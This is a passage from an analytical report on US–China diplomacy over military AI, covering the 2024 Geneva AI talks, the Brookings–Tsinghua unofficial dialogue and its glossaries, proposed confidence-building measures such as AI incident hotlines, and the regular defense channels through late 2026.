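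The purge probably also affects what the remaining officers say. The party accused Zhang Youxia of disloyalty and of forming factions, and officers who saw that have good reason to read out the approved text and add nothing.

The dismissals have not stopped contact altogether. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dong in Malaysia in autumn 2025 and treated him as his counterpart. Hegseth said afterwards that they had agreed to set up channels "to deconflict and deescalate", though AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) pointed out that such channels had existed for years. American lawmakers had also visited Dong that September. Edgar's *US lawmaker warns of military 'misunderstanding' risk with China* (2025) reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters the next day that AI, drones, cyber and space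 technology were changing so fast that either side could misunderstand the other's capabilities. Talks between middle-ranking officers have also continued, but the Americans have lost access to senior commanders who can approve anything new.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November at Woodside, near San Francisco, that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. In April 2024, their foreign ministers agreed to hold the first round, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

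Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the agencies for science, industry, economic planning and internet regulation, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

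The White House (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, whose summary the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, gave closely matching lists of the agencies at the Geneva meeting. Neither list includes the Pentagon, the PLA or China's defense ministry. Before the meeting, American officials had not said whether the defense departments would take part, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*. The White House introduced its list of Chinese agencies with the word "including", so that list may be incomplete, but the Chinese list has no such qualification. Very likely nobody in the room was responsible for a military AI system.

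American officials nevertheless told reporters before the talks that the delegates would discuss the roles AI can play in military and national security matters, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). One official complained that China's rapid use of AI, including by its military, often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The State Department had also been pressing China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, but the officials would not say whether the Geneva talks would cover that question.

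The American delegation wanted to exchange views on technical risks and on how each government was handling them at home. It ruled out a joint statement, joint research and any negotiation over technology controls. The Chinese delegation most wanted to discuss those controls. According to China-US Focus, it tried to reverse the tightening American limits on the transfer of advanced technology. It also wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI.

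Both governments published polite accounts that contained one complaint each. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had taken a stern stance on American "restrictions and pressure". *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the two accounts and shows that neither government reported the other's complaint. In their accounts, both governments acknowledged that AI brings benefits and risks and referred to the presidents' meeting in California, but neither mentioned armed forces or nuclear weapons.

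#### Why there was no second round

Geopolitechs took the friendly wording as a sign that a second round would probably follow, but none did under Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to staffing. The diplomats and White House aides who ran the channel were generalists, and their institutions had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models. The channel therefore didn't survive the change of administration in Washington.

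That helps explain 2025, but Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva. A likelier reason Beijing didn't return in those months is that it had little to gain, because Washington had excluded the subject Beijing most wanted to make progress on. This is an inference from the two agendas, not an official explanation. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, warned that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship, and singled out China's protest over restrictions.

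The subject came up again at a higher level later that summer, when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI safety with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, according to The Diplomat's *Navigating AI Competition*. In November the presidents issued their Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva dialogue with producing that agreement. The order of events is consistent with this, but the United States was already campaigning for such a pledge before Geneva, and the presidents had other ways to reach it.

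Asia Society also points out that neither government sent its arms control officials. The State Department's bureau for arms control and strategic stability and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department both have staff who know how rivals write rules about weapons. Their absence suggests that in 2024 both governments saw AI mainly as a question of technology policy and bilateral relations. In 2026 Washington gave the new AI dialogue to the Treasury, which has even less to do with weapons.

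### Where the two sides can meet

The venue determines who can attend and how much they can settle. The UN talks in the last row concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

| Venue | Who takes part | What can come out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral talks | Whomever both governments accept | Any agreement the two governments want |
| Shangri-La Dialogue, Singapore | Defense ministers, military chiefs, scholars | Speeches, and private meetings on the side |
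| Xiangshan Forum, Beijing | Military officials and scholars from many countries | Speeches, and private meetings on the side |
| REAIM summits on military AI | Governments, companies, researchers | Declarations without legal force |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Parties to a convention on conventional weapons | Treaty rules, if no party objects |

The Shangri-La Dialogue, which a British research institute organizes each year, is useful mainly for its side meetings. Austin and Wei met there in 2022. Dong gave a speech in 2024, but China then stopped sending its defense minister. Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, vice president of the PLA's National Defense University, led the delegation in 2025. In May 2026 China sent Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the same university, and Cui Tiankai, a retired diplomat, according to an article in Beijing Bulletin (2026) that is openly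 hostile to Beijing. Hegseth spoke at that meeting, and Meng joined a panel on strategic stability, where he said that the two largest nuclear powers now had no treaties, no verification and no dialogue. As a professor, Meng cannot negotiate for the Central Military Commission.

The American delegation is the junior one at the Xiangshan Forum. In September 2026, Dong called there for security dialogues on AI and asked countries to share their experience in assessing risks. The United States sent Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia. So in 2026 each defense chief spoke at one of the two forums and stayed away from the other.

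Carras was still a sensible person to hear Dong's proposal. She led the American side at the crisis communications working group's November meeting, according to UA.News, so she was in a position to raise the proposal with PLA officers.

Meetings between commanders attract less attention and may suit practical questions better. In August 2026, General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command, whose area includes Taiwan, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, at a conference of Asia-Pacific defense chiefs in Canada. UA.News describes the talks as the first in person between holders of the two posts in two years. Both men command crews that encounter each other at close range, and both increasingly command uncrewed craft. Global Times reports only that the Chinese delegation gave a speech on regional stability and held bilateral meetings, including with the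 Americans.

At the first REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summit, in The Hague in 2023, governments declared that humans must remain responsible when armed forces use AI. Before the 2024 summit in Seoul, The Diplomat published an argument for moving from that principle to concrete guidelines, such as what an operator may do at each step of a decision. A large summit can help governments agree on such wording, but it is a poor place to learn how a rival applies it, because no armed force will describe its procedures to dozens of delegations. The United States also promotes a separate declaration on responsible military use of AI, which some 53 countries, but not China, had signed by May 2024, according to Breaking Defense.

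The UN talks could produce binding law, but they work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The parties also disagree about what to ban, and China's proposal is narrow. Software that analyzes intelligence or helps detect an attack is not a weapon, so any treaty on autonomous weapons could leave out the uses of AI most likely to mislead a commander.

### Officers and engineers, or diplomats first

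The Cold War record supports sending officers. Naval staffs negotiated the 1972 rules for encounters at sea because they knew which maneuvers were dangerous and which they could give up. Talks on military AI need similar knowledge. "Human control" means little until someone who has worked in a command post explains when a person checks the machine's recommendation, what that person can see and how many seconds remain. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Diplomats would struggle to write those scenarios without help from officers.

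Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks (DefenseScoop, 2024). He had the experience the Geneva delegations appear to have lacked. But the meeting was unofficial, so nobody there could commit a government.

Several analysts see a role for technical experts. The Center for Data Innovation argues that scientists and companies understand the systems best and could make the talks less political. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. In views summarized by AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. She proposes technical exchanges on safety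 testing, exercises based on shared scenarios, and work on common terms.

I doubt that engineers would make the talks much less political.

 

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in the same collection of Chinese views that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington had defined alone. Engineers would have the same dispute, because a testing standard determines which systems count as dangerous.

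Secrecy is another obstacle. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that AI talks were worth holding because they would show Washington where China was succeeding, failing or vulnerable. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as adding that the United States might then learn how to exploit those weaknesses. Such remarks would give Chinese security officials who read them good reason not to send engineers to the talks.

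The main argument for starting with diplomats is that PLA officers are unlikely to raise a subject that their leadership has not approved. They present even routine maritime talks as carrying out what the two presidents agreed. The Soviet case was similar. Moscow was slow to accept Johnson's offer of naval talks, but once it did, the naval staffs reached agreement quickly.

The Geneva talks, however, had a mandate from both presidents, and no second round followed. Asia Society concludes that leaders' approval without capable institutions produces "a channel, not a process". Its analysis concerns advanced commercial models, where the agencies that understand the technology often lack power over it. For example, the American center that tests these models cannot stop a company from releasing one, and in April 2026 the White House forced out the center's new head after four days.

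An armed force both operates its AI systems and sets the rules for using them, so the people who understand the systems are closer to the people with authority over them than in civilian AI. This strengthens the case for including officers in the talks once political leaders have approved the subject.

That approval is still incomplete. VOA reports that no written statement from the November 2026 talks includes the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. An American officer could cite Bessent's account in a meeting, but a PLA officer would take a risk by citing a promise Beijing has not published. The diplomats' most useful next step would be to get that understanding into a text both governments release, so officers on both sides can start discussing what it requires.

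## Unofficial talks and the agendas they draft

Scholars and retired officials began discussing military AI more than four years before the first official US–China meeting on AI. A retired official can propose wording to the other side and later withdraw it without changing any government's position. If both sides keep the wording, participants can brief former colleagues still in office or send them a draft. Serving officials then start from wording that someone on the other side has already accepted.

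Jack Shanahan, a retired general who attended the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, told DefenseScoop that unofficial talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command should inform official ones. He and a former senior US official asked the outlet to hold its story until the meeting ended, to "protect the process". This secrecy helps people speak freely but makes it hard for outsiders to trace what happens to an idea afterwards.

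### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The best-documented of these talks are between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. After a conference session on AI in July 2019, Brookings approached the center's chair, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the first round took place that October. The two sides had held 11 rounds, in third countries, or online during the pandemic, by the time several participants described the talks in Brookings' webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, put the total at 14 by June 2026. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, according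 to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, was leading the American team in early 2025. The Chinese speakers at the webinar were academics, including Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS. She said the experts had discussed how weapons identify targets, whether they comply with international law, and what data developers train them on.

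Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the participants published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on set topics. He thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. Each side could see that the other understood the dangers. This weakened the common argument that a country should rush because a careless rival would field unsafe systems anyway.

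The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-game specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and nobody could tell which country owned the weapon. Americans and Chinese later played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choice of subject showed what it feared most.

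### Two glossaries

Early on, the participants noticed that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they produced two glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Brookings (2024) published the American one that August and has added to it twice, most recently in January 2026. The American team warns that none of its definitions is official. CISS published the Chinese glossary in several parts. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its members wanted to understand why their definitions differed, not just agree on a single one.

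A negotiator could easily misunderstand what the other side means by "autonomous weapon." The American glossary uses the Pentagon's definition, which includes weapons that choose their own targets even if an operator can override them. China's proposed ban excludes any weapon that its operator can recall after launch. A drone that chooses its own targets but has a working abort command is therefore autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but falls outside China's ban. An American who heard Beijing endorse a ban on autonomous weapons might mistakenly think China was giving up a large class of drones.

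"Meaningful human control" is harder to define. Under the American definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target and the circumstances to act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must also make human control effective.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of CISS, replying to Sisson, distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop". A human in the loop usually means someone who must approve an action, and a human on the loop someone who watches and can stop it. Sun accepts either arrangement for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Kahl, in another reply, wants a person to authorize any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. A ship's defense system that fires unless a sailor stops it could satisfy Sun's standard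 but not Kahl's. Neither man was stating his government's policy, but their governments could sign a sentence on human control and understand it in these different ways. Sun adds that the human role is often just a formality, so even an agreed definition would leave open whether anybody was really deciding.

"Strategic stability" carries a similar risk. The American glossary defines it narrowly, in military terms, while Xinhua has applied it to the whole US–China relationship. If an American proposed talks on strategic stability, intending to discuss missile-warning software, a Chinese counterpart might expect to discuss tariffs.

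### What reached the governments

Kahl claimed a major success for the dialogue in the webinar. He said its participants had found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima.

But American officials were already working on the idea. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he and a colleague, Chris McGuire, were thinking about AI and nuclear weapons while in government. Before the Geneva talks in May 2024, the State Department was also pressing Beijing for a pledge. The unofficial talks may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, but no Chinese official is publicly known to have said so.

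Chinese participants disagree about how much influence such talks have. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the CISS collection that they have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. Xiao Qian was less positive at a Beijing forum in July 2025, eight months after Lima, where, according to Xinhua (2025), she said that scientists' efforts to warn about military AI had yet to receive much attention or respect from governments. Xiao had taken part in the dialogue from the start and had every reason to claim credit for Lima, so her remark is good evidence that the dialogue's influence was limited.

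### The agenda so far

Sun and Kahl replied to Sisson in a set of essays that members of both teams published together. Each author signed only their own part, so the set is not an agreed text. Sisson's essay describes a crisis in four phases. First, an AI system fails, or a government uses it dangerously. Second, the other side sees only the resulting action, such as a drone attack. Third, the action does damage. Fourth, the injured country responds, perhaps with AI systems that may fail too.

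Sisson wants the two governments to agree first on how to choose which dangers to tackle. They could rank the dangers by probability and seriousness, but nobody can estimate the probabilities. They could count the scenarios in which each kind of system might start a crisis, but they would miss some. They could start with the systems closest to military use, but they would have to guess how fast the technology will develop. Sun suggests starting with systems near deployment and watching the rest.

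Kahl worries more about checking compliance. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets. He therefore proposes eight measures that might be useful even without a verifiable agreement. The table's right-hand column gives an estimate of what a government would have to reveal for each measure.

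| Measure | What a government would reveal |
|---|---|
| Shared list of AI failures and incidents | Categories, with no need for real cases |
| Shared definitions of dangerous acts, such as accidental or intentional disruption | Its preferred wording |
| Exchange of testing principles for AI in surveillance, command and weapons | How it documents tests, but no code |
| Notice of exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, with safety lessons afterwards | When it is exercising, and some faults |
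| Standard messages for when an AI-enabled system has unintended effects | That one of its systems went wrong |
| Ways to verify messages on official channels, and a pledge not to fake them | A checking procedure |
| Human authorization for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters | One of its rules for opening fire |
| A pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command | Nothing, though compliance would be very hard to check |

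The exercise notices and incident messages are similar to Cold War measures. The measure against faked messages is newer, and it is needed because a hotline is of little use if the person answering suspects that the caller's voice is synthetic.

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in the dialogue, made further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, or attacking nuclear command systems, on its own. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of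 meaningful human control.

These proposals are weaker than Kahl's in one important respect, because Sisson's rule, as reported, would allow an AI attack on the other country's nuclear command if a person ordered it. Kahl would have each country promise never to make such an attack. Sisson's rule would prevent some accidents, but a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would be just as alarmed if a person had ordered the intrusion.

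Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, one side could use it to explain whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation, but neither government had formally adopted the recommendations. The essays appeared shortly before the September summit, where the two governments agreed on their civilian AI channel. The published version probably came too late to shape that agreement, although the authors may have briefed officials earlier.

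### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Encounters between drones and warships may be easier to regulate than cyberattacks. In 2021 the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how autonomous military craft behave near other countries' forces. The obvious provisions to borrow from the 1972 agreement are its rules against simulated attacks and dangerous approaches, its common signals and its regular reviews.

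Such an agreement would also need a way for a craft to signal that it is autonomous, such as a particular pattern of lights, a radio message or a new entry in the navies' signal code. Deciding what the signal should mean is harder. The American glossary distinguishes a remotely operated craft, which a person elsewhere is actively controlling, from an autonomous weapon, which can choose and attack a target by itself. A destroyer captain facing an empty boat needs to know whether anybody can answer a radio call and whether the boat may fire without human approval, and a light that means only "no crew aboard" would not show either.

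Navies might refuse to signal anything more precise, because doing so would reveal how far they trust their software. A government could also cheat by steering a boat remotely while it displayed the autonomous signal, then blaming a deliberate provocation on a software fault. The agreement should therefore make the owner responsible for whatever the craft does, whichever mode it is in. Kahl's proposed rule on human authorization would help, since any shot would then be either ordered by a person or a violation of the rule.

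### A modest first exchange

The two governments could begin by exchanging short papers on a few subjects without revealing what their weapons can do. Each could define five or six terms and give an example of something that falls just outside each definition. For "human control", a government might say whether the term covers a defense system that fires unless somebody stops it.

Each side could also explain who must approve an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon already publishes its rules, which require senior officials to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Schneider said in January 2025 that the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China. China would therefore have to write something new in exchange for a document that is already public, so American negotiators may need to offer more, perhaps an account of how a review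 works in practice.

A paper on testing could list which kinds of software changes require new tests, without giving test results. Each military should also name an office that answers questions about AI incidents at any hour. Qi suggests a short template for the first message, covering when the incident happened, what it affected, how confident the sender is about who caused it, any signs of faking, and what the sender has done to contain it. Under his plan, officials would establish what was happening and leave blame for later.

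In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend a similarly modest approach to the civilian talks. Delegations pairing senior officials with technical experts would exchange technical practices but not negotiate.

Some analysts would start with nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) urged Trump in May to move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear matters than on other AI or nuclear questions, and announces a project to find measures that Beijing and a range of American leaders might accept.

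Sun is more cautious. He writes in the CISS collection that the two governments should first deepen the principles they already share and not rush into substantive military talks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would instead break nuclear operations into steps to find where AI is dangerous. An exchange of definitions fits this advice fairly well because it would spell out a principle both presidents have already accepted, but notices of drone exercises would probably have to wait.

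### Who speaks for the PLA?

One objection to these talks is that the Chinese professors who take part command no forces. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, nobody volunteered an answer until Schneider said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. CISS says it does commissioned research for ministries including foreign affairs, science and finance, but it doesn't name the defense ministry.

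The objection is right that what Xiao or Sun says about how humans should supervise a weapon isn't evidence of what PLA crews do. An American negotiator would be mistaken to treat Sun's acceptance of a human "on the loop" as a Chinese concession.

A draft can be useful without the PLA's authority. Scholars whose center works for Chinese ministries have reason to avoid publishing proposals those ministries would find unacceptable, so their essays give some indication of what Beijing might tolerate. The scholars can also relay American explanations to people in government. On the American side, Kahl served under Biden and may also have little influence with the Trump administration.

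The Pentagon can test whether the PLA shares the scholars' views by giving serving PLA officers a definition or a draft procedure at an official meeting and asking for a written reply. Even if the PLA rejected the wording, the Americans would learn more about its position from the reply than from another round of unofficial talks.

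## Regular defense talks between the United States and China

A Pentagon official could give PLA officers a draft definition of human control through four channels: the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group, and occasional contacts between the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific and a Chinese theater commander.

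All four sets of talks had resumed by late 2026, after Beijing broke off most military contact in August 2022. The published accounts of their main meetings since then do not mention any discussion of AI, autonomous weapons or uncrewed craft between the two sides.

### The policy talks

The Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, Taiwan and Mongolia leads the American delegation. The Chinese delegation is led by a major general who is deputy director of the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation. The talks are nominally annual, but the two sides met in person in January 2020, remotely in September 2021, and not again until January 2024. The next round was eight months later, and the one after that followed fifteen months later.

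The talks mostly produce a schedule. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024), officials use them partly to set the program of military exchanges for the rest of the year. The talks would therefore be a natural place to start a first military exchange on AI, because the officials can schedule a meeting of specialists without settling anything about AI themselves.

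The January 2024 round focused on resuming contact. Three weeks earlier, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, General Charles Q. Brown, had held a video call with General Liu Zhenli, his nearest Chinese equivalent. *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) quotes the Chinese Defense Ministry as saying afterwards that it wanted a stable relationship "on the basis of equality and respect". The ministry also urged the United States to take China's concerns seriously.

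### One round, step by step: Beijing, September 2024

The September 2024 round is a good one to follow because both governments published accounts and the Pentagon also briefed reporters beforehand.

Before the delegation's meetings in Beijing, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in Singapore on May 31, and Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command held a video call on September 9 with General Wu Yanan, head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command. A senior American official told reporters ahead of the Beijing meetings that the relationship was "intensely competitive" and that talks did not change the American approach to China, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Delegation to Hold Talks With Chinese Counterparts in Beijing* (2024).

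Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary, went first to the Xiangshan Forum. According to Global Times, he told a Chinese participant there that he planned to visit the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and the participant called this "a good thing". Later accounts of the trip don't show whether he visited the academy.

Chase then met Major General Ye Jiang on September 14 and 15. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), Chase welcomed the military exchanges held since January and pressed the PLA to complete the outstanding ones before the end of the year. He then raised concerns about Chinese actions against Philippine vessels in the South China Sea, Chinese support for Russia's arms industry, North Korean provocations, and peace in the Taiwan Strait. The readout doesn't include any of Ye's replies.

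The Chinese Defense Ministry's summary, as CGTN (2024) carried it, covers the substance of the talks in one sentence: the two sides exchanged views on military relations, their next interactions and "issues of common concern". It gives the co-chairs' titles but not their names. Both accounts therefore confirm who met, at what level, and that they discussed future contacts. The American account is the only source for what was said about Taiwan, Russia and the Philippines.

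Even the formal American readout was incomplete. It doesn't mention the Middle East, but *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China* (Clark, 2024), an article from the Pentagon's own news service, reports that the delegation urged China to encourage de-escalation there. The Pentagon evidently omitted the subject without meaning to hide it, so a topic's absence from a readout is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

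Neither government announced an agreement after the talks, and a senior American official repeated that China was the Pentagon's "pacing challenge", the rival against which it measures its own forces. On September 26, the Chinese spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said the recent contacts could help avoid miscalculation. He also told Washington to "recalibrate its strategic perception on China" (Jiang, 2024, *China calls on US to stabilize, improve military ties*).

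This round took place between the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 and the presidents' Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November. The Pentagon's senior China official and a PLA general met for two days, and neither account of the meeting mentions AI. They may have discussed it, but it seems likelier that the two governments prepared the Lima statement through the White House and the foreign ministries, and that the defense officials kept to their usual topics.

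### Fewer complaints in December 2025

The talks moved to Washington on December 15 and 16, 2025. Ye Jiang again led the Chinese side, and Alvaro Smith had taken over from Chase. *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), published by the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon), is very different from earlier readouts. It doesn't mention Taiwan, the Philippines, Russia or North Korea. Smith supported "a wider range" of communication with the PLA to help strategic stability and de-escalation, and described American interests in the region as significant but "scoped and reasonable".

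In July 2026, at a Chinese Embassy event for the PLA's 99th anniversary, Smith said communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson 2026, Stars and Stripes). The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke there and listed four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge, starting with Taiwan. Smith's claim should be discounted somewhat because he was describing his own department's work, but the 2026 calendar does support it as far as frequency is concerned. There is less evidence of progress on substance. The December readout leaves out the old complaints but adds no new subject in their place.

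### The maritime meetings and the 2014 rules

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement has the most regular timetable of the four channels. The two defense ministers signed it in January 1998, and it was the first confidence-building measure between the two militaries, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026). One working group meets each spring, and a second meets in November alongside an annual meeting of generals and admirals. After the 2022 suspension, the meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

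The United States sends officers from Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard. An official from the Pentagon's policy office joined them in Shanghai in November 2026. The PLA Navy hosts the talks or leads the Chinese side, but it did not disclose who attended the Shanghai session.

The meetings follow a yearly cycle. In Honolulu in November 2025, the officers reviewed "typical cases" of encounters, assessed how well crews had followed the agreed rules, and exchanged ideas on topics for 2026, according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). In Hawaii on May 28 and 29, 2026, they assessed compliance since that meeting and discussed safety measures, Global Times reported. In Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, they reviewed the year and fixed the topics for 2027, so a subject left out then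 may have to wait a year.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much good the talks do. In 2025 both sides agreed that the meetings had helped frontline crews behave more professionally and safely, but they were judging their own work, and their statements include no count of incidents. The American summaries don't help either. The only substantive detail in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) is that operators discussed how to reduce "unsafe and unprofessional encounters", and the command used the same phrase to describe the Shanghai meetings a year later.

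The Chinese summaries vary more. The PLA Navy ended its November 2025 and May 2026 summaries by condemning close-in reconnaissance and American operations in the name of free navigation. Press reports of its November 2026 summary include no such passage, possibly because Xi and Trump were meeting in Shenzhen that week.

These officers review the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, which the two defense ministries adopted in November 2014. The ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft in 2015. The UA.News report on the Shanghai meetings confuses these rules with the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a multilateral document that the United States, China and other Pacific navies approved at a naval symposium in 2014. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, called the code "a confidence building measure to enhance safety at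 sea" in remarks to a Chinese general, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command published.

The code and the rules both work much like the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, and they also ask captains to make contact early. The bilateral rules have an advantage over the multilateral code because the two governments meet regularly to check whether crews are following them.

### The crisis working group and its memorandum

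The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group is more junior. At its November 2026 meeting in Washington, Cynthia Carras, a principal director in the Pentagon's policy office, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the PLA's international cooperation office. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China counts this as the fourth meeting since the group began in 2020, so the group has not met every year.

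The only agreement the Pentagon announced was that "practical communication measures" were important. Beijing said nothing for ten days. On November 13, Defense Ministry spokesman Chen Xi confirmed the meeting when a reporter asked about the American statement. Xinhua published the exchange in Chinese and English.

The group's most concrete business is probably the planned memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. Chinese state television reported on September 26, after Xi's visit to Washington, that the two militaries had agreed to sign it as soon as possible, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026). The broadcaster also reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place in November. The two governments thus handled military crisis communication and the risks of AI separately, as they had in January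 2024, when Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok. There they welcomed the return of military contact and planned the first AI dialogue as separate items.

As of early December 2026, no signing of the memorandum had been reported. The delay appears to come from Washington. Three people told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department seemed to differ over what the memorandum should cover, and one of the three said that Beijing wanted to conclude it. These sources are anonymous, so their account of a dispute inside the US government deserves some caution, especially since it makes Beijing look eager. World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, summarized the report on the eve of the Shenzhen summit, and the Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* repeated it in early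 December without adding any later news of the memorandum.

Analysts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) consider the existing channels suitable for tactical incidents, such as an accidental collision, but too low-level for a crisis over Taiwan, the South China Sea, Korea or nuclear weapons. The argument over scope matters for AI because a narrow memorandum about ships and aircraft could cover a drone that strays or opens fire, but a false alarm from software that watches for missile launches would need the wider version. Neither government has published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers either kind of event.

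### Regional commanders

Regional commanders have no fixed schedule for contact. They talk when both attend the same conference or when both governments approve a video call, and the public result is usually a photograph and a sentence or two. These contacts were once more ambitious. When Harris spoke to his Chinese host in 2015, Chinese warships were visiting Florida and California, and the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was about to visit Shanghai with a destroyer.

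Paparo and General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command first met in Victoria, Canada, at a conference of defense chiefs held from August 31 to September 2, 2026. The American side said the two men discussed keeping lines of communication open between senior commanders, reducing the risk of miscalculation, and operating their forces safely, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). Neither side disclosed whether they discussed Taiwan.

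AI was on the program of the wider conference, which brought together military leaders from 29 countries and territories. United Daily News reported that discussions there covered AI-assisted decision-making. Paparo and Yang both attended, but there is no evidence that they discussed AI with each other.

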